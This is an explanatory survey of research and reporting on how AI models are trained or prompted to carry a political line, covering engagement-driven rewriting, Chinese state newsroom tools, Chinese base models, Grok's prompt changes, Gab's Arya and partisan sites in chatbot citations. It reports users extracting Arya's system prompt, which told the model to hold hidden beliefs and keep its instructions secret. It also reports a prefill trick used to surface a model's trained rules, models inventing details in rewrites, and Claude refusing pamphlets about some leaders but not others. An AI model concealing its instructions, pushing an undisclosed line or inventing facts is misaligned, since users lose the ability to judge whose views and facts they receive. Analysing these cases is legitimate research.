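A news company may want to use a model to make its articles more engaging without changing their politics. In *Balancing Engagement and Polarization*, Cheng, Ofek and Yoganarasimhan (2025) studied this with 13,508 New York Times articles. GPT-4o mini rated how engaging and how politically divisive each article was, on a scale from 1 to 10. The more engaging articles were also more divisive, even after the researchers controlled for topic. When they asked the same model to rewrite the articles to be more engaging, the median score for divisiveness, which they call polarisation, rose from 6 to 7.

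Their remedy is a version of DPO with two goals. It gives every possible rewrite a combined reward:

Reward = w₁ × engagement reward + w₂ × reward for low polarisation

The weights add up to 1. Suppose one rewrite scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for low polarisation, while another scores 0.6 for each. With equal weights, the second has the higher total, 0.6 to 0.5. If engagement has a weight of 0.9, the first has the higher total, 0.74 to 0.6.

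The researchers applied this to Llama 3 8B in three steps. They first trained it with LoRA to rewrite articles to be more engaging. They then trained a scoring function on pairs of rewrites to give the less polarising one a higher score. Finally, they ran DPO on pairs that differed in engagement, with the scoring function included in the calculation. GPT-4o mini wrote all the rewrites used for training, so they used Gemini 1.5 Flash to judge the results. The table shows the average change from the original article.

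| Model | Engagement | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for engagement only | +2.57 | +1.75 |
| Trained for both goals, equal weights | +2.13 | +0.80 |
| Trained for both, starting from less polarising rewrites | −0.05 | −0.78 |

The second model kept most of the gain in engagement and avoided more than half of the increase in polarisation, though it still moved away from the newspaper's original level. The weights gave only loose control, since raising the weight on polarisation from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered polarisation by about 0.6 points but lowered engagement by more, about 1.1 points.

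Cheng and colleagues describe the result as keeping to the firm's editorial stance, but they use that term for the direction and degree of slant. They assume that each original article already has the right amount of slant. The model can therefore take its slant from the article it is rewriting, without any information about the New York Times's positions. A polarisation score cannot measure whether the rewrite matches those positions, because two articles can be equally divisive while taking opposite sides.

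A manual check of 983 rewritten articles also found signs of invented material in 3 per cent of them. In one of the paper's examples of unverifiable text, the rewritten version of a report on protests in Hong Kong added a ten-year-old boy who had been separated from his parents in the crowd and a quotation from his grateful father.

### A left-leaning target built from 5,656 events

The same study also used real journalism to train a model towards a chosen slant. The researchers collected 9,982 news events from AllSides, which places coverage from the left, centre and right side by side, and kept the 5,656 events that had coverage from all three. For each event, they had only the opening paragraph from each outlet. The left-leaning sources include CNN, NPR and CBS News, and the right-leaning ones include Fox News, National Review and Newsmax.

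In one experiment, a hypothetical company has neutral articles and wants a moderately left-leaning version. The model first learned to rewrite a centre paragraph as the left-leaning paragraph about the same event. One version was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), with the left-leaning paragraph as the preferred answer and the right-leaning one as the rejected answer. A second version was trained on both left-leaning and right-leaning preferences, weighted equally, to keep the slant moderate. Gemini compared both versions' output on 534 test articles with the original centre paragraphs.

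| Model | Left-leaning slant | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning preference only | +1.29 | +1.50 |
| Both preferences, equal weights | +0.16 | +0.62 |

Both models moved in the intended direction, though the second barely moved and its median change was zero. The researchers set no numerical target, so it is hard to say how close either model came. They also compared the rewrites only with the centre coverage, although they had the left-leaning outlets' own paragraphs on the same events. If those paragraphs score 1.3 points further left than the centre ones, the first model matched them almost exactly on average, but if they score 3 points further left, it moved less than half the way.

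Cheng and colleagues say that changing the weights could produce any desired level of slant. That is plausible, but they report this experiment with only one pair of weights. Even with perfect control over the level, the model would write like an average left-leaning outlet, since it learned from whichever left-leaning source AllSides had chosen for each event. The opening paragraphs of news reports are also unlikely to contain an outlet's position on a policy, which it would normally argue in an editorial.

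### An early generator of biased news

Researchers were turning real articles into slanted ones well before chatbots became popular. In *Viable Threat on News Reading* (2020), Gupta, Nguyen and colleagues wanted to show that a dishonest news aggregator could slant articles this way to influence its readers. They used a classifier to rate 139,668 articles from 15 US sources, then trained one copy of GPT-2 on the left-leaning articles and another on the right-leaning ones. They also tuned GROVER, which writes an article to fit a given headline, author, date and website, so a user could ask for a story as if from CNN or the right-wing news site Breitbart.

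In the first part of the reader test, 80 people saw pairs of short excerpts and had to pick the one a human had written. They chose the machine's text 49 per cent of the time with GPT-2 and 46 per cent with GROVER, so they did little better than guessing. In the second part, 24 people with some college education and brief training in media bias rated machine-written excerpts. They saw a left or right bias 92 per cent of the time, and their choice matched the automatic rating 63 per cent of the time.

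The 92 per cent figure is weak evidence that the bias was obvious. People could choose only "left", "right" or "can't say", so they could not label a text neutral, and the test included no human-written articles for comparison. The 63 per cent figure is above chance, but readers and the classifier still often disagreed. GROVER could write under the name of a particular outlet, but Gupta and colleagues did not test whether readers could tell a fake CNN story from a fake story by another left-leaning outlet.

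### Classifiers that recognise the publisher

Several of these studies use a classifier to judge the political slant of a text. Many classifiers learn from articles labeled with their publisher's political rating, so every New York Times article counts as liberal, including those by conservative columnists. The easiest way for a classifier to get these labels right is to recognize each publisher's articles, which it can do without detecting political slant.

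In *POLOR*, Jararweh and Mueen (2024) measured this problem by training a classifier on publisher labels and testing it on one set of articles labelled in two ways. It was 91 per cent accurate against publisher labels but only 68 per cent accurate against labels from people who had judged the text.

Part of that gap arises because the publisher labels were less evenly split than the human ones. Always choosing the more common label would be right 74 per cent of the time with publisher labels and 51 per cent with human ones, so the classifier beat that rule by 17 points in both cases. A fairer comparison is the share of the rule's errors that the classifier avoided, which was about two-thirds with publisher labels and one-third with human ones. The classifier had still learned more about publishers than about the politics of individual articles.

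To reduce the problem, Jararweh and Mueen trained their classifier to treat sentences from different publishers on the same side as similar, and sentences from opposite sides as different. On articles from three outlets left out of training, accuracy rose from 62 to 74 per cent, but that test had only 39 articles, all about two criminal cases, so the gain was about five articles. On a set of about 6,000 articles, accuracy rose from 63 to 68 per cent.

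A model that had learned only a newspaper's headline style and favourite phrases could seem to share its politics if an ordinary classifier trained on publisher labels were used to measure slant.

### What would prove a match

A convincing test would measure a model's agreement with the outlet's stance on issues absent from its training. The model would also have to match that stance more closely than a similar model trained on other outlets on the same political side, and raters would have to judge its answers with the publisher's name and house style removed.

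A researcher could read the editorials of the invented left-leaning paper that opposes fuel subsidies and find 40 issues on which it has a clear position. The paper takes the usual view of the left on 28 of them and departs from it on 12. The researcher removes every article about these issues from the paper's archive and tunes a model on the rest. The researcher then tunes a second model on the same amount of text from other left-leaning papers, with the same issues removed, and gives a third model no extra training.

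Each model then writes a short argument on each of the 40 issues. An editing program restates every answer in plain language and removes the newspaper's name, slogans and typical phrases. Raters who don't know which model wrote an answer mark its position, and the researcher counts how often that position matches the newspaper's.

| Model | Usual left-wing view (28 issues) | Exceptions (12 issues) | All 40 issues |
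|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned on the paper | 25 | 7 | 32 (80%) |
| Tuned on other left-leaning papers | 26 | 2 | 28 (70%) |
| Untuned | 21 | 3 | 24 (60%) |

Tuning the model on the newspaper's own archive raises its agreement with the newspaper from 60 to 80 per cent. The model tuned on other newspapers reaches 70 per cent, so half of that gain comes from learning the views of the left in general. On the 28 ordinary issues, the newspaper's own archive gives no advantage over the other newspapers. The evidence that the model matches this newspaper in particular comes from the exceptions, where it is right seven times and the other tuned model twice.

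Twelve exceptions are too few to be sure which model is better. Suppose that only the newspaper's model is right on six of them, and only the other tuned model is right on one. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight. With 24 exceptions and the same proportions, the split would be 12 to 2, and one at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in 77. The researcher therefore needs a newspaper that disagrees with its own side fairly often, or a long list of issues.

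Removing articles from the archive may not be enough, because the original model's pretraining data could include the same editorials. Testing the model on positions the newspaper first took after that data ends would avoid this problem. Another useful check would be to give an untuned model the newspaper's name and ask it to answer as the newspaper would. In the study of partisan tweets, GPT-3 came within about one item of the tuned models when given only a party label, and a large current model may already have learned a famous newspaper's views.

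The researcher could also tune one model on each of two left-leaning newspapers and check whether each model agrees more with the newspaper it was tuned on than with the other. This would reveal a model that had only become better at arguing any left-wing case.

A model could fail the test and still be useful. Some of a newspaper's positions may depend on an owner's interests or an old campaign, and nobody could work them out from its articles on other subjects. A newspaper that needs help only with issues it has already covered could keep its articles on those issues in the training data and check that the model reproduces its positions. The harder test, which leaves those articles out, shows whether the model can extend the editorial line to a new issue.

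### How far the experiments get

Measured against that test, the studies support much narrower conclusions.

| Study | What the model learned from | What the researchers compared it with | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Four outlets, one at a time | Opinions of each outlet's audience | Some match with the audience |
| Feng and colleagues | Many outlets or forums, pooled by side | Political Compass | A match in side, mostly weak |
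| Jiang and colleagues | Each party's tweets | Voters' ratings of people and groups | A match in side |
| He and colleagues | Both parties' tweets | Stance, emotion and moral language in real tweets | A match in tone more than in stance |
| Cheng and colleagues | Left-leaning outlets, pooled | Centre coverage of the same events | A shift towards one side |
| Gupta and colleagues | Many outlets, pooled by side | Automatic ratings and readers' judgements | Fluent text and a weak match in side |

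None of these six experiments shows that a model learned one outlet's own stances, mostly because the researchers were asking other questions. The results therefore don't show that a model can't learn them. Two experiments with other kinds of text give some reason to think it can. The Swiss model argued differently for each party, and scripted Chinese news changed Llama 2 more than other news from state-controlled newspapers did.

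Some first checks would take little work with the existing material. Chu and colleagues could test each of their models on the other three audiences. Cheng and colleagues could score the left-leaning paragraphs they already have, and could train on a single outlet if AllSides chose it often enough. The best subject for the full test would be a newspaper that publishes regular editorials, because researchers could read its stances there instead of inferring them from its news coverage.

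## Tools built to carry an outlet's, an owner's or a state's line

Several organisations have built tools meant to express the views of an outlet, an owner or a government. They describe their aims in detail but publish few test results, and no published experiment has shown that a model learned one outlet's own stances.

### China Daily's version of Llama

Engineers at China Daily, the Chinese state's main English-language newspaper, have fine-tuned Meta's open-weight model Llama to help write the paper. In *Shaping the “Media Mind” of Large Language Models*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that general models have too little knowledge of Chinese political terms and may therefore produce biased or mistaken reports. They want fine-tuning to teach the model the "correct formulations and core viewpoints", so that it represents national positions properly and protects national interests.

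Their training text came from three sources:

- government white papers, policy documents, official statements and laws
- China Daily's own news reports, editorials, columns and longer articles
- matching Chinese and English texts, including official documents and press releases

Editors and journalists labelled the material by theme and tone (positive, neutral or negative). The engineers then trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama with LoRA at rank 16. They also used several commercial models, wrote prompts to elicit China Daily's style, and added word blacklists and filters.

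The published scores cover only headlines. The tuned model improved on the original Llama by 29 per cent overall.

| Quality | Newspaper headlines | New media headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +13% | +26% |
| Relevance | +17% | +28% |
| Creativity | +28% | +20% |
| Conciseness | +50% | +55% |
| Overall | +26% | +32% |

These scores measure quality rather than stance. A headline about a trade dispute could be accurate, relevant, creative and short while favouring either country. The largest gain was in conciseness, which is one of the easiest things to teach. The engineers do not say how many headlines there were or who scored them.

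Experienced editors also reviewed the model's articles for accuracy, fluency and fit with the newspaper's style, paying particular attention to policy and international disputes. That review could have caught wrong positions, but Han and colleagues report no results from it. A simple test would be to question the tuned and original models on issues where the government has a published position, and count how often each model matches it. The tuned model would probably match more often, since a small amount of scripted news shifted Llama 2 in the experiment by Waight and colleagues.

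Even a perfect score would not show whether the model had learned the newspaper's line or the government's, because much of the training text comes from the government and the newspaper is supposed to convey the same positions. Official positions also change, and a model trained on last year's white papers may keep defending a policy the government has dropped. A state outlet therefore has to keep retraining its model or give it current documents.

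Besides drafting, China Daily uses the model to support a system that tracks foreign opinion about China and alerts editors when criticism rises quickly. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, the newspaper also hired Tencent Cloud in 2024 to build a system that automates news production and content review. Its editor-in-chief, Qu Yingpu, has written that AI is turning from a tool for understanding foreign audiences into one for reaching them. He adds that staff must keep strict control of the political direction when they use it.

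### Xinhua Yudian

Xinhua, China's state news agency, has built an AI agent called Xinhua Yudian, or "Xinhua lexicon", for readers and officials rather than for its own newsroom. In June 2026, Reuters reported from stock exchange filings that Xinhuanet, the agency's online company, planned to invest over 1.1 billion yuan (about 150 million dollars) in it. According to the filings, it is a tool for learning, researching and spreading Xi Jinping Thought, the official name for the Chinese leader's political ideas. Its functions include checking that documents quote Xi correctly.

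Xinhua launched Yudian on 26 June. Xinhua (2026) lists seven functions, including studying political theory, answering questions about the news, checking claims and drafting articles. Cao (2026) reports in *新华语典验收通过 打造权威AI时政资讯智能体标杆* that the intended customers are party and government bodies, universities, research institutes and state-owned companies. In *主动拥抱人工智能时代的积极尝试* (2026), Xinhua's long article about the launch, an official in Shenzhen explained the appeal by saying that large models solve the problem of how to write and Yudian solves the problem of what to write.

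Xinhua does not name the underlying model. It reports a corpus of several hundred billion characters, sorted with more than a thousand labels, and fine-tuning on a scale of hundreds of billions, apparently meaning parameters. The team also built hundreds of thousands of links from statements to their official sources. A promotional article, Xinhua's *新华语典，重磅发布！* (2026), adds that the corpus updates in real time as the agency publishes, which would let the tool look up current wording and avoid outdated positions. A separate set of rules screens for risks, including ideological ones. An answer's slant can therefore come from the tuning, the retrieved articles or the filter, and an outsider cannot tell which.

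Much of the editing concerns single words. In Xinhua's November 2026 column *新华走笔丨“典悟”新华*, one of the product's managers describes sending the model's answers to experienced editors. Some answers read well but confused *kaocha* and *shicha*, two words for an official's inspection visit, or placed a sensitive location under the wrong administration. A general test of political slant would miss such mistakes, but readers of official Chinese would notice them at once. The manager says several hundred thousand people use the product.

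Before the launch, a panel from the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, the Central Party School, technical institutes and Tsinghua University reviewed and approved the tool. The panel questioned the team about accuracy, safety and other matters, but Cao does not report any scores. Some panel members warned that AI carries hidden ideological risks and asked Xinhua to teach officials and young people about AI's limits.

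Xinhua describes its aims differently at home and abroad. The English launch report quotes its president, Fu Hua, on political theories, mainstream values, advanced culture and authoritative information. In the Chinese report, *新华社权威AI时政资讯智能体“新华语典”正式上线* (Dong, 2026), he also promises to defend cultural and ideological security. The English report omits this promise, which is the most direct statement of the tool's political purpose.

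Chinese readers can see it easily, and Xinhua also labels some of what the tool writes. On launch day, Xinhua published *新华典评丨打造AI时代的可信之“典* (2026), a commentary praising Yudian that ends with a note that the Yudian app helped write it. The agency's newspaper ran more than 20 such commentaries in about a month, and Xinhua says hundreds of outlets republished the first one.

But officials who use the tool to draft speeches and reports will publish them under their own names. If the tool becomes popular, it could therefore add to the official wording that Waight and colleagues found across other websites, and later models might learn that wording from pages with no visible connection to Xinhua.

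The China Cyberspace Research Institute, part of the country's internet regulator, developed a more narrowly focused model. The Decoder's *China tests "Xi Jinping LLM" as a politically aligned language model*, which relies on South China Morning Post reporting, describes a model based on Xi Jinping Thought and other internet-related subjects that fit the official position. It could answer questions, write reports and translate between Chinese and English. The institute kept the model closed and was still testing it internally, so the only evidence of its quality is the institute's own claim that an authoritative corpus produces professional answers.

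### Products built abroad on Chinese models

A company's product can also carry a state's line by accident if it is built on a model that already does. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues at the China Media Project tested models from ten companies, some of them Chinese and others building on Chinese open-weight models. They found official Chinese narratives in answers from all ten. The Swedish Psychological Defence Agency, a government body whose work includes countering foreign influence, funded the study.

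The researchers distinguish two ways such narratives appear. Some answers state the official position briefly and firmly, in the language of Chinese diplomats. Others look like ordinary chatbot answers but put the achievements first, limit the criticism to one heading and follow it with the government's reply. Filters that look for refusals or slogans would not catch the second type.

| Product | Base model | What the researchers report |
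|---|---|---|
| Abeja, Japan | Qwen2.5 | When a question added the Chinese name for the disputed Senkaku Islands, the model claimed they had always been Chinese |
| NurAI, Malaysia | DeepSeek V3 | In Malay, it would not recommend Uyghur cultural exchanges and mentioned security |
| A university's model, United Arab Emirates | Qwen2.5 | It described abuses in UAE-run prisons in Yemen in English, but called the same information unreliable in Arabic |

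Abeja is a listed company with support from Google and Nvidia, and Japan's economy ministry has given it grants to develop models. Nothing suggests it wanted to promote Beijing's views. Yet when the researchers asked about human rights in Xinjiang, one answer described the model as Alibaba's and as inclined to support the Chinese government's position. Abeja's developers had apparently tuned the model for Japanese without checking what it would write about China.

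NurAI's Malaysian developer, Zetrix AI, advertises it as a model aligned with Islamic law and built it with technical help from DeepSeek. When asked in English about Malaysia's and Indonesia's positions on gay and transgender rights, NurAI emphasised the difficulties gay and transgender people face, but in Malay and Indonesian it urged them to reform. Urging reform fits the product's stated purpose, but its answers about Xinjiang are harder to explain this way, since many Malaysian Muslims sympathise with the Uyghurs. One product can therefore combine a line its builder chose with another that came with the base model.

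The UAE model's Arabic answer defended the UAE's government, not China's, and DeepSeek-based models from Indian companies refused to answer questions about Prime Minister Narendra Modi's democratic record. Developers can build models that shield a government without a Chinese base model, but a free and capable one makes it cheaper.

Filters outside the model enforce part of the official line. When Colville and colleagues ran a downloadable version of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, it repeated official positions on Taiwan's democracy and religious freedom. The version on the company's international website could search the web and gave balanced answers on both. But when asked about Xinjiang, the website began an answer based on international sources, then stopped and showed a refusal. *Controlling information in the age of AI* reports a similar case in which DeepSeek was asked for a list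 of Chinese Nobel laureates, and the whole answer disappeared as the name of the dissident Liu Xiaobo began to appear. Downloading a model removes this kind of filter but not what the model learned in training.

The study is qualitative, so "ten out of ten" does not measure how often these models give slanted answers or how strongly they slant them. When the researchers doubted a first answer, they usually asked the question three times, which is too few to separate an effect from chance in some of their examples. NurAI gave a balanced answer about the history of Taiwan as "its own country" but an official one when the question misspelled "its" as "it's". The apostrophe may have changed the answer, or the difference may have been chance. The main tests also include no American models for comparison, though those can favour the Chinese government too when they answer in Chinese.

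One technique Colville and colleagues used is especially weak evidence. To expose a Qwen3 model's hidden reasoning, they wrote the start of it themselves, with a sentence about needing to remember its fine-tuning on what to say about China, followed by the number 1. The model continued the list with rules such as staying positive and avoiding criticism, which they take to be rules from its training. But a language model continues the text it is given, and this text was the start of a list of rules about China. Repeating the test with Brazil or France in place of China would show whether the model had learned the rules in training or made them up to fit the prompt.

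The finding that official positions survive further tuning is still credible, because the answers about Xinjiang and the disputed islands needed no such trick. It also makes technical sense, because a developer who tunes a model for Japanese factories or Islamic law has no reason to include examples about Taiwan. Removing the official positions would take money and good knowledge of Chinese politics. Many open licences do not require a company to name its base model, so its customers may not know to look for the problem.

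Russia is not known to have a comparable product. Its best-documented effort is to influence existing chatbots through networks of pro-Kremlin websites, whose articles the chatbots may find or learn from. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that at least one such site has increased its output with generative AI. According to a Russian research firm cited by Colville and colleagues, Chinese models are the most often deployed in Russia, so some Russian users may be getting the Chinese government's line.

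### An owner's changes to Grok

Changing a system prompt is faster than retraining a model, because new instructions take effect immediately. xAI, the company Elon Musk founded, had to explain several such changes to Grok in 2025. In February, users found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added the instruction without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on Musk's social network X. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it started publishing Grok's prompts.

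In early July, xAI added an instruction that Grok should not avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days, Grok was praising Hitler in public replies. xAI deleted the instruction and apologised. It blamed a code update that was live for 16 hours. The company said the update had brought back old instructions and led Grok to echo extremist posts.

Another episode that month shows that an owner's views can influence a model even if nobody writes them into the prompt. Users noticed that the new Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on divisive subjects. xAI said that when asked for an opinion, the model had none of its own, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction to the prompt for the model to form its answers independently of both the company and Musk.

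Published prompts show only part of what a company does to a model, because they do not include changes made through training. In June 2025, for example, Musk announced a plan to have Grok rewrite its own training material, correcting what he saw as errors, and then to retrain the model on the result. The right-leaning answers on gender that outside tests found in 2026 could come from training, from instructions or from the posts that Grok retrieves.

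### Gab's Arya

Gab has been more open than xAI about wanting a partisan product. Its advertising presented its chatbot, Arya, as conservative, but didn't disclose the specific beliefs Arya was instructed to hold. In 2024, users got an early version of Arya to reveal its system prompt, which listed those beliefs, including that the 2020 US election was rigged, that climate change is a scam and that accounts of the Holocaust are exaggerated. The prompt also instructed Arya to keep its instructions secret.

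Arya still gave only left-leaning arguments in half of its answers to The Washington Post in 2026. If Gab still relies mainly on a list of beliefs, this could be because the list affects only answers on the subjects it covers, while the rest reflect the base model's tendencies. The right-leaning prompts that Graham and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 had a similarly narrow effect. However, Gab may have changed its method since 2024, and the Post's sample was small.

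### An encyclopedia writes down its rules

A Nordic online encyclopedia began instead by asking its editors what a good answer looks like. Enni, Bilstrup and colleagues (2026), in *Editorial Alignment*, describe two workshops they ran there while building a chatbot that answers from the encyclopedia's articles. They call the method editorial alignment. Editors cannot check answers a model writes on demand, so their standards have to be part of the system.

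The researchers expected that editors would find it hard to state their standards in the abstract, so they asked four senior editors to each choose and edit three of 20 answers that an early version had given to users. One editor objected to an answer about a form of neurodivergence because it was accurate but left out context, which could strengthen a prejudice. The group then read four answers that the researchers had used a Claude model to write in deliberately wrong styles, including one for schoolchildren and one with emojis. The editors rejected the chatty tone and, in doing so, stated rules that nobody had managed to state before.

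The team's standard has five values and twelve rules. An answer should open with a summary, show how the system understood the question, define essential concepts, and put historical facts in their time and place. It should not address readers directly, make assumptions about them, or pass moral or emotional judgements. The team applied the standard without fine-tuning, mainly through the text the model receives with each question and limits on the form of its answers. Anyone can therefore read the rules and check an answer against them, which is impossible when a model learns a house style from an archive.

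The case has limits as a model for newspapers. Most of the rules concern style and clarity, and the encyclopedia avoids judgements, so it has no editorial line to encode on a topic such as fuel subsidies. Enni and colleagues do not measure how often the chatbot follows the rules. They have published the standard but not the encyclopedia's name, so the encyclopedia's users would have trouble finding the standard. They also admit that the editors gained influence but not power, since management owns the project and can override the standard.

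Other encyclopedias have published less. Sweden's Nationalencyklopedin offers schools an AI assistant but has no public standard for its answers, although it is apparently working on a policy. Norway's Store Norske Leksikon tried building a chatbot and decided not to launch it because it did not want to be responsible for invented facts.

### An outlet's right to its own voice

A newspaper is free to argue for a carbon tax in its editorials, and it can reasonably claim the right to a chatbot that does the same. Its readers chose the paper partly for its views, and its editors answer for what it publishes. Enni and colleagues point out that a ready-made model comes with values its commercial developer chose, so an outlet that uses one unchanged lets those values shape what it publishes. The same argument applies to countries and communities that the big American models serve badly. Colville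 and colleagues quote Singapore's digital minister, who doubts that models trained mainly on English text will meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours.

The main objection to these tools is that readers often can't tell whose views they are reading. An editorial appears under the outlet's masthead, and critics can quote it, but a chatbot's answer to a private question leaves no public record, and the next reader may get a different answer. The outlet may not know what answers its tool has given.

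The name on a product also does not always identify the source of its political line. Abeja's customers knew they were using a Japanese model, but its answers about Xinjiang came from a Chinese one. A state's limits can also appear in a product that no government helped make. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports on a study by Meta's Oversight Board in which Claude agreed to write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but declined to write one criticising the leader of China, the king of Thailand or the crown prince of Saudi Arabia. Users who asked about only one of these people would not have noticed the difference.

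Disclosure answers much of this objection, but only if readers can turn to other sources. Xinhua Yudian's purpose is stated quite openly, at least in Chinese. But Chinese law requires every public chatbot in the country to respect the same political limits, so a user who distrusts Xinhua's answer cannot easily get a dissenting one from a competitor. A state that also controls the alternatives can use its tool to shut down debate, rather than just add a view to it as one newspaper among many would.

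An editorial line is also harder to justify in a general assistant than in a newspaper's own chatbot. People ask Grok about tax law, medicine and football, and most of them are not looking for its owner's opinion of South Africa. A company that wants such a product to take sides should say so where users will see it, and announce changes before users discover them.

For an outlet, the most useful disclosure would be in the answer itself. Suppose the left-leaning paper that opposes fuel subsidies builds a chatbot, and a reader asks whether the government should bring them back. The chatbot could say no, because subsidies encourage driving and cash payments would help poor households more. Or it could first say that the paper has opposed fuel subsidies for years, then give the same two reasons and link to the editorials. Both answers take the paper's stance, but only the second tells the reader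 whose stance it is and lets them check whether the chatbot has reported it correctly.

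## Slant that enters through the sources a chatbot cites

A chatbot that links to its sources lets readers check its answers, but those answers then depend on which pages the search found. If most of the pages favour one side, the answer can too, without any change to the model's weights. In the test by Li and colleagues, state media articles moved a model towards one country's territorial claims in this way.

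### From a question to a cited answer

A chatbot with web search usually works in four steps. The model turns the user's question into search queries. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages from its index. The system picks some of those pages and gives their text to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer from that text and adds links.

Suppose a voter asks a chatbot which of two candidates for Congress cares more about housing. Supporters of one candidate have published a dozen articles about that candidate's housing plan, and the local newspaper has published one article about both candidates. The chatbot's search may return mostly the supporters' articles. Every sentence in its answer could be true, but the answer would describe one plan in detail and barely mention the other.

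A chatbot's links are an imperfect record of the sources it used. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a test by a group that tracks disinformation, found that Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the researchers had to read the answers to work out which sources the model had used.

### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

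Before the 2026 midterm elections, NewsGuard, a US company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked seven chatbots about election races. The prompts involved six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites that look like local news. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited one or more of these sites, and only one answer mentioned a site's political ties. In 7.7 per cent of answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

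The share of answers that cited these sites ranged from 29 per cent for Grok to 71 per cent for ChatGPT. The published percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot. If that is the number, one answer changes a chatbot's share by about four percentage points, so the order of the chatbots in the middle of the ranking means little.

Readers would have trouble spotting such sites by name. In Alaska, a progressive media group runs The Alaska Independent, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet, has no connection with The Alaska Independent.

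Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 per cent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 per cent. That gap is weak evidence that the models are biased towards the left, because the progressive networks published much more often during the period. The overall figure also does not measure how often chatbots cite partisan sites on election questions in general, since NewsGuard chose prompts related to 12 known sites.

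NewsGuard has a financial interest in the audit's result. It sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini, so it benefits when chatbots fail to label their sources. Its analysts wrote the audit for Politico, which did not repeat the test.

NPR found a similar problem in October with a different set of sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) describes how NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers. Gemini never cited them, though it declined to answer seven questions.

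The network promoted mostly Democrats. Ten of its sites posed as local news outlets, each covering one Democratic candidate in a competitive House race. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the Michigan candidate Sean McCann. When NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in McCann's district cared about affordability, the chatbot put him first, said he had the most detailed published plan and linked to the Beacon.

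NPR could not find out who ran the sites. The operator set them all up on 15 September, and they began appearing in ChatGPT's answers less than six weeks later. The operator explicitly allowed AI crawlers, published many articles in question-and-answer form, and supplied plain-text lists of the articles for language models to read.

The difference between ChatGPT and Gemini suggests that the search system matters at least as much as the web. Google attributes Gemini's result to search rankings that block spam. But one of the sites appeared on Google's first results page in early October, above the election reference site Ballotpedia, until Google acted against the site for breaking the company's rules.

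NPR at first asked each question only once, and chatbots' answers vary. After hearing from OpenAI, NPR repeated one query five times. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only some of the answers said McCann's plan was the most detailed. A chatbot can therefore keep citing a partisan source without always repeating its message.

### Preferences among named outlets

Models also differ in which search results they use. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested whether an outlet's name affects that choice. They gave 12 mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B, pairs of news stories with the same content but different outlets' names, and asked each model to choose the story with higher journalistic standards. They controlled for the order of the stories, so a model with no preference would choose each outlet about half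 the time.

The larger models had strong preferences and largely agreed with each other, generally ranking left-leaning and centrist outlets above right-leaning ones. A model's answers to direct questions about outlets often did not match its choices between stories, so asking a chatbot which newspapers it trusts is a poor test of which ones it favors when choosing stories.

The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides. For each event, a model chose one of three articles, from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. The conditions differed in what the model saw:

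- **Names hidden:** only the headlines and text.
- **Names shown:** the headlines, text and outlets.
- **Names swapped:** the same articles with the outlets' names exchanged, so that an article from Fox News might appear under CNN's name.
- **Instruction added:** a prompt not to favour any particular source.

Showing the outlets' names substantially affected most models' choices. Swapping the names also clearly shifted the choices, which means the models weren't judging the text alone. Articles from right-leaning outlets did better under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The names therefore strengthened an existing tendency to pass over right-leaning articles.

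This preference is part of the model's weights, but it affects an answer only when the model is shown who published a page. It may be partly reasonable, because some outlets check facts more carefully than others and a model that ignored reputation would be easy to fool. Khan and colleagues do not say whether the preferences are desirable, but the swaps show that a model can favor an article because of the reputation of an outlet that did not write it.

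GPT-4.1 Nano chose the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80 per cent of the time when it saw the service's name, but only 53 per cent when it saw the service's handle on X. If a model judges a source largely by its name, a partisan site with a name like a trusted newspaper's might benefit, although the researchers did not test this with fake local news.

Telling the models not to be biased did little and sometimes made them favour left-leaning and centrist outlets more. More specific instructions worked better in a separate shopping test, where asking GPT-4.1 Nano to prioritise price made it choose the cheapest seller 70 per cent of the time, up from 48 per cent. A developer might therefore get a more balanced set of sources by asking for one from each side than by asking for neutrality.

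### Browsers that tone down the news

A model's summary of a page can be less slanted than the original. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, collected 13,777 articles from 15 US outlets and had the browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet summarise each one. A language model then rated the political slant of the articles and summaries.

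On average, only 28.3 per cent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 per cent of right-leaning ones received a less slanted summary, while 94.7 per cent of neutral articles received a neutral one. Each browser toned down about 1,650 slanted articles and added slant to about 440 neutral ones. Random labelling errors would tend to produce similar numbers of changes in both directions, so they are unlikely to explain the whole reduction in slant.

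The browsers did not treat the two parties equally.

| Stance of the article | Share with a more neutral summary |
|---|---|
| Favourable to Democrats | 34.9% |
| Hostile to Democrats | 33.3% |
| Favourable to Republicans | 41.2% |
| Hostile to Republicans | 22.6% |

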